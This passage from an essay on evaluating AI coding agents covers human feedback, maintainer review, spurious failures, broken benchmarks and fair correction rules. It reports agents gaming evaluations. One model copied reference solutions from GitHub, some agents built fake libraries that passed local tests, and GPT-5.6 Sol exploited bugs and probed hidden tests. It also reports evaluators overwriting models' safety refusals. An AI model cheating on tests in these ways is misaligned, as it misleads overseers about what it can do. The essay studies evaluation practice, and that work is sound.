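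It is unclear how closely any of these simulations match real people. When Wu and colleagues asked four people to tell simulated users from real ones, the four chose the simulated user as the real one 46 per cent of the time, close to chance. But a simulated user can sound human and still give more help than a person would. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulating models with 451 real people and found the models too cooperative, which raised agents' success rates above those with real users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones. Both studies used customer-service tasks, so the size of the error for coding is unknown.

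Users also differ. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) argues that an interactive benchmark must state whose interactions it represents. Raghavendra and colleagues' benchmark simulated a fussy expert, a type of user common in real sessions. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.8 solved 22.7 per cent of tasks with this user and 29.3 per cent with a neutral user who gave the requirements more readily.

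None of these experiments measured the effect of feedback on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The newest models that received feedback from real people were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't finished

People still have work to do after the tests pass. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* examined code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the scoring tests, which it couldn't see, in 38 per cent of its attempts. METR's reviewers then read 15 of its submissions, including 4 that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

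All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and two had other weaknesses, such as hard-to-read code. One passed even though it did not correctly do what the task required.

METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each submission usable. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 submissions and 26 minutes for the 4 that passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. Writing the code from scratch had taken about 78 minutes.

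Time to fix shows differences that a pass rate does not. By these estimates, repairing a typical failed submission would take less time than starting over, while a typical passing one still needed about a third of the original work. The estimates are very rough because the reviewers had not written the original code and judged each submission by comparing it with the human solution. The figure for passing code comes from only four submissions.

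Fixing these submissions would take 36 minutes less on average than writing the code from scratch, but that doesn't guarantee that the agent saved time overall. If instructing the agent and understanding its code takes longer than that, the developer would have been faster working alone (assuming that METR's estimates cover only the fixing). METR suggested that the unfinished work might help explain why experienced developers in an earlier experiment took about 20 per cent longer with the AI tools of early 2025. That slowdown shouldn't be applied to current tools. METR (2026) tested newer tools but considered the results unreliable, mainly because many developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI.

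The estimates may also overstate how much work a person has to do. METR notes that some faults might be easy to fix by telling the agent that it forgot the documentation. In that case, the person would spend a minute writing a message and the agent would make the fix.

### Adjusting for reviewers who disagree

In March 2026, METR published a larger review, this time by maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests (proposals to merge a change) by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The code came from five models released in 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the tasks came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the pull requests.

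Maintainers can reject good code because of personal taste or a misunderstanding. To measure this, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of these changes.

METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes approved gets an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. This adjustment would be correct if maintainers approved acceptable code 68 per cent of the time and never approved unacceptable code. If they sometimes approve unacceptable code, the adjusted rate is too high.

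The average approval rate was 34.9 percentage points below the agents' test pass rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that roughly 58 per cent of the agents' attempts passed the tests and 23 per cent won approval, or 33 per cent after the adjustment.

METR counted every attempt that failed the tests as a rejection, which would be unfair if the tests often rejected good code. To check, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed attempts at 27 tasks and found only one task on which the tests had rejected a valid solution. METR also tried a more lenient standard, passing code that the maintainer thought was at least 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable, and the results were very similar.

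Some rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other parts of the project, so the tests had missed real errors. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

METR did not call the gap a limit of the models' capability. Each agent submitted once and couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments, whereas human developers usually can. METR thought better prompts and more elicitation would probably resolve many of the remaining problems, but the review didn't test this.

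### When agents can revise after review

Agents can revise their code in response to comments on GitHub, where many projects share code and review changes. Evidence from GitHub is less controlled than METR's, but it gives some idea of how well agents do this. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests by agents. Projects merged 28.3 per cent of them immediately, most often narrow, routine changes. When reviewers asked for revisions, agents often failed to complete them, and some pull requests were abandoned after subjective feedback.

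A project's decision to merge a pull request immediately or to reject it doesn't prove whether the code was good. Many pull requests by AI receive no recorded review, according to research summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). A project may also reject good code because its plans changed or it accepted somebody else's solution first.

Reviews of AI-written code also take more discussion. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that they involved 11.8 per cent more exchanges than reviews of human-written code, and that two thirds continued beyond the first round of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 25.9 per cent of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with 1.6 per cent on pull requests by people.

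*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that pull requests that were never merged had about 5 per cent more review comments and 3 per cent more revisions than merged ones. Worse code attracts more comments, so this doesn't show that feedback is useless.

Some faults appear only after the code has been merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5 per cent of agents' merged pull requests had a confirmed fix within 30 days. The odds of such a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. The original agent wrote 69.6 per cent of these fixes, although a person may have noticed the fault and asked for the fix.

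Recorded coding sessions show the corrections that users make before anyone opens a pull request. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. Users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure in 45.7 per cent of turns, and interrupted the agent in another 4.5 per cent.

Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4 per cent survived into the version the user saved to the project. Users deleted 29.8 per cent, and the agents overwrote 8.1 per cent, typically after the user objected. Users rewrote the remaining 3 per cent or so by hand. In these sessions, users mostly gave instructions or deleted code, and seldom fixed it themselves. METR's estimates of the time needed to fix code by hand therefore measure work that many users of coding agents now avoid.

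## Evaluators who fix failures by hand or count them as passes

The people in those studies mostly told the model what to change and let it make the changes. Evaluators sometimes edit the model's output themselves or work around a broken tool so that a run can continue, and occasionally they record a failed run as a pass.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case. The researchers, at METR (formerly ARC Evals), built three agents on GPT-4 and one on an early Claude model, and each attempted 12 tasks, for 48 runs in all. Some tasks involved programming, such as writing a script to restart the agent whenever its machine rebooted. A person monitored the runs and could intervene.

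Some interventions were for safety. The overseer checked actions before they affected the outside world, and in rare cases simulated the result instead of letting the action happen. Other interventions dealt with faulty tools. In one run, the browsing tool offered the agent a text field outside the visible part of the page, so the overseer scrolled down to let the agent type in it. When a command would have crashed the tool, the overseer returned a message that browsing had failed, as a better-written tool would have done automatically.

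Overseers also replaced refusals. GPT-4 and Claude declined some tasks because of their safety training, but Kinniment and colleagues wanted to know whether the agents were able to do them. The overseer therefore replaced the refusal with a general statement that the agent would go ahead, and the model continued. This happened ten times in one run of more than a hundred actions. According to Kinniment and colleagues, the replacements never contained information specific to the task. Removing a refusal doesn't help a model do a task it is incapable of, so a pass afterwards would still reflect the model's own work.

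One intervention is harder to defend. When an agent's browser reached a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, the overseer closed the session, and the agent then tried other approaches. The overseer had in effect decided for the agent that its first approach was hopeless, and recognising a failed strategy was one of the abilities Kinniment and colleagues were interested in. The agent failed the task anyway, so the help didn't raise its score. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

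### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines set out a procedure for such decisions. They divide failures into spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs, according to how widely a fix would work.

A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on nearly every task. Suppose an agent writes a correct `count_odds` function in its reply but never saves it to the file, because it assumes a person will copy it across. Adding a sentence to every prompt saying that nobody is there to help would prevent this on any task. Refusals and simple formatting mistakes are also spurious, as are failures caused by a scaffold that accidentally cuts off the end of the instructions. Failures caused by bugs in the agent's software, the task or the infrastructure always count as spurious.

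A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, an agent might read that a payment system stores prices in cents and, an hour later, write code that treats them as dollars. A reminder would correct that program but wouldn't help with the next task. The guidelines therefore count a failure as real if the agent lacked a task-specific fact or hint, and as spurious if it lacked a generally useful fact, such as today's date or how the tools work.

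A fix involves a tradeoff when it helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, an agent might test its code after every few lines and run out of tokens before finishing a large program. Telling it to test less would let it finish, but the same advice would let errors through on a short task with many special cases.

Evaluators following the guidelines first improve the agent on a development set, which is a group of practice tasks separate from the scored ones. They then run the scored tasks, fixing any spurious failures and leaving the real ones alone. They can either fix failures that are tradeoffs as if they were spurious, or try to eliminate them on the practice tasks and accept whatever failures remain.

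The off-by-one error in `count_odds` shows how hard it can be to apply these categories. If the agent submitted the faulty loop without running it, despite having plenty of tokens left, the failure is spurious according to the guidelines' examples, because a reminder to check the work could be added to every prompt. If the agent ran the function with n = 4, got the right answer and concluded that the code worked, it reasoned badly, which is closer to a real failure. The submitted program is the same in both cases, so an evaluator would have to read the log to tell them apart, and would still be guessing whether another check would have caught the error.

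The guidelines offer practical tests for whether a failure that comes from a model's habits is spurious. An attentive person without special knowledge of the subject should be able to notice and correct the failure, and it should recur in the same direction, as when a model always assumes its tasks are easier than they are. METR had not confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as expected.

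### Rerun, patch or pass

The guidelines let evaluators handle a spurious failure in three ways: fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the failure and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. Some of these options favor the model more than others.

Suppose the search tool crashes before the agent repairing the shop's monthly sales report finds the faulty condition. If an evaluator fixes the tool and starts again, the agent can complete the run and still do all the work itself. But the evaluator may mistake real failures for spurious ones. If they rerun ten real failures on tasks that the model passes 30 per cent of the time, about three will pass by chance. Those passes will raise the score and seem to result from the fix, when they actually come from resampling.

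The evaluator could instead run the search by hand, paste in the result and let the agent continue. On a task that takes many hours, this saves a lot of computing and keeps the agent's earlier work. But the evaluator has to supply exactly what the tool would have returned. Someone who knows where the bug is could easily paste in the one relevant file instead of the forty that the search would have found, which would reveal the bug's location to the agent.

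Counting the run as a pass takes no extra work, but it assumes that the agent would have done everything else correctly. If five steps remain and the agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, its chance of finishing is about 59 per cent (0.9⁵). The assumption is safer when the work is essentially complete, as with the function that the agent wrote but didn't save. Even then, the evaluator can save the file and run the scoring tests instead of assuming that they would pass.

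Under the guidelines, decisions about which runs to redo or exclude must not lower the total score. This rule suits a safety test better than a ranking, because in a ranking it would favour the model whose failures the evaluator examined most thoroughly.

### The early version of o1

METR judged an unusually large share of failures to be spurious when it tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, in late 2024. The main account is OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024). METR gave the model a varied set of multi-step tasks in virtual environments. With a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already available to the public.

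METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having it generate six options at each step and select among them. With these changes, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours for each attempt, and better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model in the simple scaffold. Only o1 had the adapted scaffold, so the comparison between the models is uneven. The improvement in o1 is better evidence that its first score understated what the model could already do.

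Even after this work, METR estimated that about 70 per cent of o1's failures were probably spurious. Some happened because o1 used the tools incorrectly, and METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. METR therefore did not consider the result a good upper bound on what the model could do with further work.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that removing even some of these failures would be a big improvement, and that those caused by unfamiliar tool formats would be very easy to fix. A METR researcher replied that the organisation's criteria for "spurious" were rather broad and covered many problems that small changes to the scaffold probably wouldn't solve. The researcher estimated that about half of the failures classified as spurious in experiments with earlier models could be fixed with little effort.

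That reply undermines the case for counting every spurious failure as a pass. The 2024 guidelines define spurious failures as easy to fix, but if the researcher was right, about half of the failures METR had classified as spurious were not easy to fix. The estimate was informal and came without a list of the failures or the attempted fixes.

### From 40 passes to 61 or 82

An invented example shows how much these judgements can affect a score. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks, and 70 per cent of its 60 failures are spurious, which makes 42 spurious failures. Fixing half of these and counting them as passes gives a score of 40 + 21 = 61 per cent, while fixing all of them gives 40 + 42 = 82 per cent. The same first attempts could therefore give a repair gap of 21 or 42 points.

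Both scores assume that a run always passes once somebody fixes the spurious fault. But a repaired run can hit another broken tool, or the model can make a real mistake later in the task. The model passed 40 of the 58 runs that had no spurious failure, or 69 per cent. If the repaired runs passed at the same rate, fixing half of the faults would raise the score to about 54 per cent, and fixing all of them would raise it to 69 per cent.

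Those lower figures may still be too high, because the runs that need patching are probably harder than average. Long tasks give an agent more chances to run into a faulty tool and more chances to go wrong afterwards.

The example also combines rates from different models. The 70 per cent comes from the early version of o1, while the estimate that half are easy to fix comes from its predecessors. METR had already tailored the scaffold to o1 and had presumably fixed some of the easiest faults, so fewer than half of the rest may have been easy to fix. But a single discovery, such as the right format for tool calls, might have fixed a large share of them at once. The calculation shows how sensitive a score can be to manual correction, but it doesn't estimate what o1 could do.

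### When the benchmark is at fault

The guidelines also list ambiguous instructions and faulty scoring as spurious failures. In those cases, the model's program may already be correct. Patching a run changes one result for one model, but correcting the task changes the test for every model tested afterwards. If scores rise after such a correction, the increase does not show whether models can repair their own code.

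Two audits in 2026 found widespread faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the 2025 model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required a particular implementation and so rejected other working solutions. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked behaviour that the task description didn't mention. The remaining faulty tasks had miscellaneous problems.

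One task was to make a diagram tool recognise Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so many valid solutions stopped with an import error before the tests could check what they did. Another task described only one of three separate problems that the original change had fixed in a mathematical function, but its tests covered all three.

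The 59.4 per cent amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the 500 in the benchmark. If a model couldn't solve any of these without luck or prior knowledge, it could earn at most 83.6 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. The fault rate in the other 362 tasks is probably much lower, because the audit concentrated on tasks that a capable model often failed.

Some models passed faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. The description didn't explicitly ask for it, but the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. A faulty test can therefore fail a model that solves the problem independently and pass one that has seen the answer. Counting failures on such tasks as passes would still leave credit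 for models that had seen the answer.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose public set has 731 tasks. In July 2026, it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the public set was broken.

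The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents. These tests let incomplete programs pass, so correcting them would lower scores.

### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. The table shows the main defect in each repaired or removed task.

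| Defect | Likely effect | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instruction doesn't state | Correct code fails | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | Correct code fails | 10 | 5 |
| The grading software or environment is faulty | Correct code fails | 228 | 19 |
| The instruction gives away part of the solution | The task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
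| The tests miss part of the required change | Incomplete code passes | 1 | 33 |
| Other | – | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 is far above OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures are counts of different things. For 223 of the repaired tasks, Dan and colleagues changed only files used in grading, for instance to stop a script from running an entire project's tests when a few would do. Such a script can run out of memory or time and make correct code fail, though not in every run.

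They repaired tasks only by correcting the instruction, and left the hidden tests unchanged. If a test checked something that the reference solution did, the instruction had to state the required behaviour without explaining how to program it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the solution, then wrote a program from the new instruction. They kept the repair only if that program passed the hidden tests. They removed most of the tasks whose tests were at fault.

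In one task, agents had to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the old instruction led them to report `Sample.app`, while the test expected `Sample`. No agent in the earlier trials had passed. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems in the comparison solved the task. The earlier failures were weak evidence of the models' programming ability because the models had lacked one arbitrary detail.

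Other failures disappeared without any change to the instruction or the model's code. The old grading software couldn't install its tests if the agent had edited one of the same supporting files, even when a correct solution required that edit. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 had failed a total of 44 runs for this reason.

Dan and colleagues also tried to stop agents from passing tasks they hadn't solved. During development, one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When the evaluators blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. Some agents that couldn't download a software library made a fake version, which passed the tests on the agent's own machine but failed when the evaluators applied the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project.

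On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 per cent of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 99.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 96.9 per cent. Opus 5 failed only four tasks, so fixing its failures by hand could add at most 0.6 percentage points. Some models' scores may be too high, since the projects and their solutions were public before the models' release. Dan and colleagues also looked for faults in the benchmark partly by studying the failures of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so they were more likely to find faults that lowered those two models' scores. Other checks covered the whole benchmark and should have reduced that bias.

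*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a still stricter standard of proof in its audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used for training. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol looked for test requirements that might reject a correct program. To confirm each suspected flaw, a coding agent had to write an alternative solution that followed the task description but failed the tests. The audit confirmed flaws in 1,091 tasks, or 48 per cent, though the two models' agents still disagreed about 128 of them. Because the agents deliberately made their solutions differ from the reference on the disputed detail, the result shows how many tasks can fail a correct program. The share of ordinary correct programs that do fail could be much smaller.

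### The regrading of CORE-Bench

In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench more than doubled within days, partly because of changes to the scaffold and partly because of manual grading. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. The agent must install the software, run it and answer questions about the output. Opus 4.5 had scored 42 per cent in the standard scaffold that the benchmark's developers used for all models.

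One of them, Sayash Kapoor, explained what happened next in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and its score rose to 78 per cent. Carlini also pointed out errors in the grading. After the developers manually accepted the model's answers on eight tasks and removed a task that was impossible because a dataset was no longer online, the score rose to 95 per cent.

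So 36 of the 53 points came from the scaffold and 17 from correcting the benchmark. Only the 36 points are a gain from elicitation, because the model did something in Claude Code that it had not managed before, while the manual regrading left its answers unchanged.

Some of the grading errors came from how the developers had set the range of accepted answers. They had run each task three times and based the range on the variation between runs, which had seemed reasonable. But when all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, so an answer with a tiny rounding difference was marked wrong. Other errors occurred when the model used a valid method that the developers had not expected. These problems had been much less apparent when the best agents scored about 20 per cent.

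The 95 per cent isn't directly comparable with older scores, because the manual check covered only one model's answers and earlier agents might also have lost marks for valid work. The check also corrected only answers that the software had wrongly rejected. The scaffold's effect varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44 to 62 per cent with Claude Code, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the standard scaffold.

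### Current practice

The 2024 guidelines were written for evaluators who patch individual runs. Much of the work published in 2026 focuses on finding out why runs fail, so that evaluators can fix the software or the task and run it again.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators can't interpret a score without reading the record of what the agent did. They collected cases in which scores were too low. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. A bug in METR's scoring led to a 16 per cent underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Refusals still often count as failures, whereas Kinniment's team replaced them. In their own study of an airline customer-service benchmark, Kirgis and colleagues found that faulty and ambiguous tasks led to an underestimate of nearly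 50 per cent in pass^5, the probability that all five attempts succeed.

Reading every log of a large evaluation takes a lot of time, so evaluators need some idea of where to look first. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that when a task fails in every one of many trials, evaluators suspect a broken task or grader before blaming the model. This pattern isn't proof, because a task that is too hard for the model can also fail every time.

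Logs can also expose scores that are too high. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that a scaffold supplied with a customer-service benchmark included some of the benchmark's own tasks among its worked examples, and dropped that scaffold's results from its analysis.

Evaluators still rerun some failures. In a comparison of three scaffolds, Dan and colleagues allowed every model and scaffold one more run if an attempt had not passed when it reached the time limit or the infrastructure killed it. Replacing a crashed run is reasonable because it has no proper result, but a run that used up its time did have one, so rerunning it gave the agent a second attempt.

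They left another kind of spurious failure in the scores. In 13 of 5,778 runs, the grader crashed because the agent had rebuilt part of the project with a different version of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) from the one used in grading. Seven of these crashes affected the model Kimi K3, five in a scaffold called Pi and two in one called OpenCode. OpenCode led Pi by 1.7 points with that model, the only significant difference between scaffolds for the two stronger models. If all seven runs had passed, the lead would have been about 1.2 points.

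Evaluators of the most capable agents increasingly have to decide how to treat suspicious passes. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025, leaving out spurious failures raised its estimate for GPT-5 only from 2 hours 17 minutes to 2 hours 41 minutes. The treatment of suspicious results mattered far more when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated by exploiting bugs or using forbidden methods. In one case, it designed its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

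| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as passes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which can underestimate an agent's ability because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, and counting them as passes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Rerunning the tasks with the loopholes closed would give better evidence, provided that the model didn't find others.

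None of these evaluations estimated what share of failures were spurious for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the 70 per cent figure for the early version of o1 can't be assumed to apply to them.

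## Which corrections a fair evaluation may allow

Whether a correction is fair depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has evaluators decide this first, before they choose tasks or scoring. Evaluators of coding models usually want to know one of three things, each of which calls for different rules on corrections: the most a model could do, how useful it will be in practice, or whether it is better than another model.

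### The most a model could do

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a model could help somebody break into computer systems. Attackers won't stop at the first failure. They can run the model again, show it its error messages, reword the prompt and replace a broken tool. A failure that they could get past with moderate effort doesn't protect anyone, so the evaluator should get past it too. But the evaluator shouldn't give the model knowledge that the attackers don't have.

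By this reasoning, blind resampling, self-repair, better general instructions and repaired tools are all fair. A person's diagnosis of an error is fair only if the people whose use of the model is being tested could have made it. The AI Security Institute similarly judges a model's abilities against the technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power of different kinds of attacker. A hint from a security expert could be fair in a test of what experts might do with the model, but it would exaggerate what a novice could do.

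This approach has no natural end, because any model passes with enough help. Even ordinary elicitation can make a large difference. The Institute cites research in which it improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, evaluators therefore need only declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. They don't have to rule out that somebody who tried 100 strategies would find a good one within a week. Another team can later test the declaration by trying to beat the score. The score estimates what a stated amount of effort can achieve, and the true maximum may be higher.

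### Usefulness in practice

A company choosing a coding tool wants to know what its own developers will get from it. Those developers will make some corrections and not others, and each correction takes time or money. The evaluation should therefore allow the corrections they would make, and count the time and money spent on them.

Whether a retry should count can depend on how easily a user could check the result. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British AI safety institutes, tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. On tasks where a user could efficiently check the result, they counted a model as successful if any of several attempts succeeded. o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 cybersecurity challenges in at least one of ten attempts, and 35 per cent in an average attempt. A user who can recognise a working solution could get the higher success rate by running o1 up to ten times on each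 challenge.

A fair evaluation may also allow human feedback if it reports that the score applies only to an AI system working with a person. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University recommend that evaluators say whether a result applies to a system working with a person or alone. They point out that 90 per cent accuracy may be enough when a person works alongside the system but too low when it acts by itself.

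No single score describes all users, though. A team with thorough tests can use self-repair with little extra effort, while a beginner may not notice that the program is wrong. Each organisation could test models on its own work, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a method for this in August 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Evaluators who publish for a general audience can't do that, but they can report results for each correction separately and let readers pick the corrections they would use.

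### Which of two models is better

When two models are compared, any difference in their scores should come from the models themselves, so both need the same scoring, the same number of attempts and the same rules for using them. Automatic self-repair and blind resampling can meet this condition if both models get the same budget. Manual patches usually can't, because an evaluator who reads one model's failures more closely will find more of them to excuse.

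But identical conditions may suit one model better than the other. US AISI and UK AISI warned of this in their o1 report. They had adapted their scaffolds to handle o1's trouble with calling tools and formatting its output. On CORE-Bench, switching the scaffold to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 36 points.

The choice of scaffold mattered much less in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). METR compared the developers' scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, with two of its own. In ReAct, the simpler of METR's two, the agent takes one action at a time and looks at the result. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. When METR repeatedly resampled its data at random, Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5 per cent.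 Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR looked for technical faults in tasks where the developers' scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, did much worse than its own, and re-scored correct answers that the software had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. This search could only help the developers' scaffolds, so the finding that they did not outperform METR's is more convincing. The test covered only two models, both from 2025.

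The choice of scaffold can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 70 per cent in scaffold X and 55 in scaffold Y, while model B scores 60 in X and 65 in Y. A leads by 10 points in X, B leads by 10 in Y, and A leads by 5 if each uses its better scaffold. B is the better choice for a company that already uses Y. For a general comparison, the evaluator can spend equal effort on finding a good scaffold for each model, choose the scaffolds using practice tasks, and publish all four scores.

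### Five hard cases

The table applies these rules to five failures.

| Failure | What could the model do? | How useful is it? | Which model is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program uses Python's `math` library without importing it | Let the model fix it | Let the model fix it if users would see the error | Allow a fix only if both models get a repair round |
| The function has the wrong name, although the task gave the right one | Let the model rename it | Count the cost of a quick fix | Allow a fix only if both models get a repair round |
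| The model needs a hint to use another algorithm | Give it only if the people in question would know it | Give it if users would, and count their time | Don't give it |
| The evaluator's tool crashes | Fix the tool and rerun | Fix and rerun, unless users have the same tool | Fix and rerun all affected runs of both models |
| The agent stops with most of its budget left | Tell it to continue | Count a message from the user | Give both the same automatic reminder |

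A missing import is the easiest case because Python's error message identifies the problem and nearly any developer would see it. An evaluator could add the missing line, but returning the error to the model takes little effort and makes clear who fixed the program.

When a model uses the wrong name, the evaluator must first check whether the task gave the right one. If it didn't, the evaluator should correct the task and retest every model, whatever the evaluation's purpose. If it did, the mistake resembles the simple formatting errors that METR's 2024 guidelines treat as spurious. A safety evaluator can let the model correct the mistake, but an evaluator comparing models may want the score to reflect whether they follow such instructions.

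The algorithm hint supplies part of the solution. Suppose the model's program looks for duplicates among a million numbers by comparing every pair. That takes about 500 billion comparisons, and the program runs out of time. A person who tells the model to sort the numbers first has solved the hardest part of the task for it. A standard line in every prompt, such as "check that your program is fast enough for the largest input", would be fair because it contains nothing specific to this task. Giving two models the same sorting hint doesn't make the comparison fair, because the hint helps only a model whose program was too slow.

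A tool crash doesn't reflect the model's ability unless the model's own code caused it, for example by using up the memory. If a faulty search tool returns nothing and the affected runs continue, some may still pass. The evaluator should rerun all the affected runs, including those that passed, because rerunning only the failures would give the model an extra attempt.

Under METR's guidelines, giving up on the whole task with plenty of budget left is spurious, abandoning one approach too quickly is a tradeoff, and hitting a limit that the evaluator set wrongly is a bug. METR found that GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a report to a user who didn't exist, sometimes offering to do more work. Telling such an agent to continue is reasonable, but the software should do this before grading, whenever an agent stops with enough budget left. If the message arrives only after the scoring tests have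 failed, the agent also learns that its work is wrong.

Kirgis and colleagues note that a deliberate, tight budget limit distorts a test of a model's general ability, but is part of what is being measured if the test concerns one particular combination of model, scaffold and budget.

One score therefore can't serve all three purposes. If an evaluator fixes every fault that a determined attacker could get past, the score is a good estimate of what the model could do. But it would mislead a company whose developers won't make those fixes, and it would unfairly favor the model over a rival whose faults nobody had fixed.

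### Comparing models with people

People also correct their mistakes before submitting work. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. Both groups could run and revise their code before submitting it. Comparing a person's finished program with a model's first draft would be much less fair.

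METR uses only the successful human attempts to decide how long a task takes. Its results therefore show how difficult a task an agent can complete, but not whether the agent succeeds more often than people would.

Comparisons between agents and people can also be unfair when only the people get to revise their code after feedback from others. In METR's maintainer reviews, for example, agents had no chance to revise. An evaluator could correct this by letting agents respond to the reviewers, or by comparing the agents' code with what people wrote before any review.

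An evaluator can also make the conditions equal by giving the agent and the person the same budget. US AISI and UK AISI spent much less on each model than they would have paid a person to do the tasks, and warned that their results might understate what the models could do relative to people. With a budget equal to a person's pay, an agent could have many more rounds of self-repair. The evaluator would also have to count the cost of any human help against that budget. If an engineer spends half an hour explaining a bug in a program that would take a person 40 minutes to write, the agent has saved at most ten minutes.

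### Limits on the evaluator's judgement

The Network says that tuning prompts on the scored tasks is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests exploring on two to five tasks, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of all tasks, and keeping 20 to 30 per cent for the final score.

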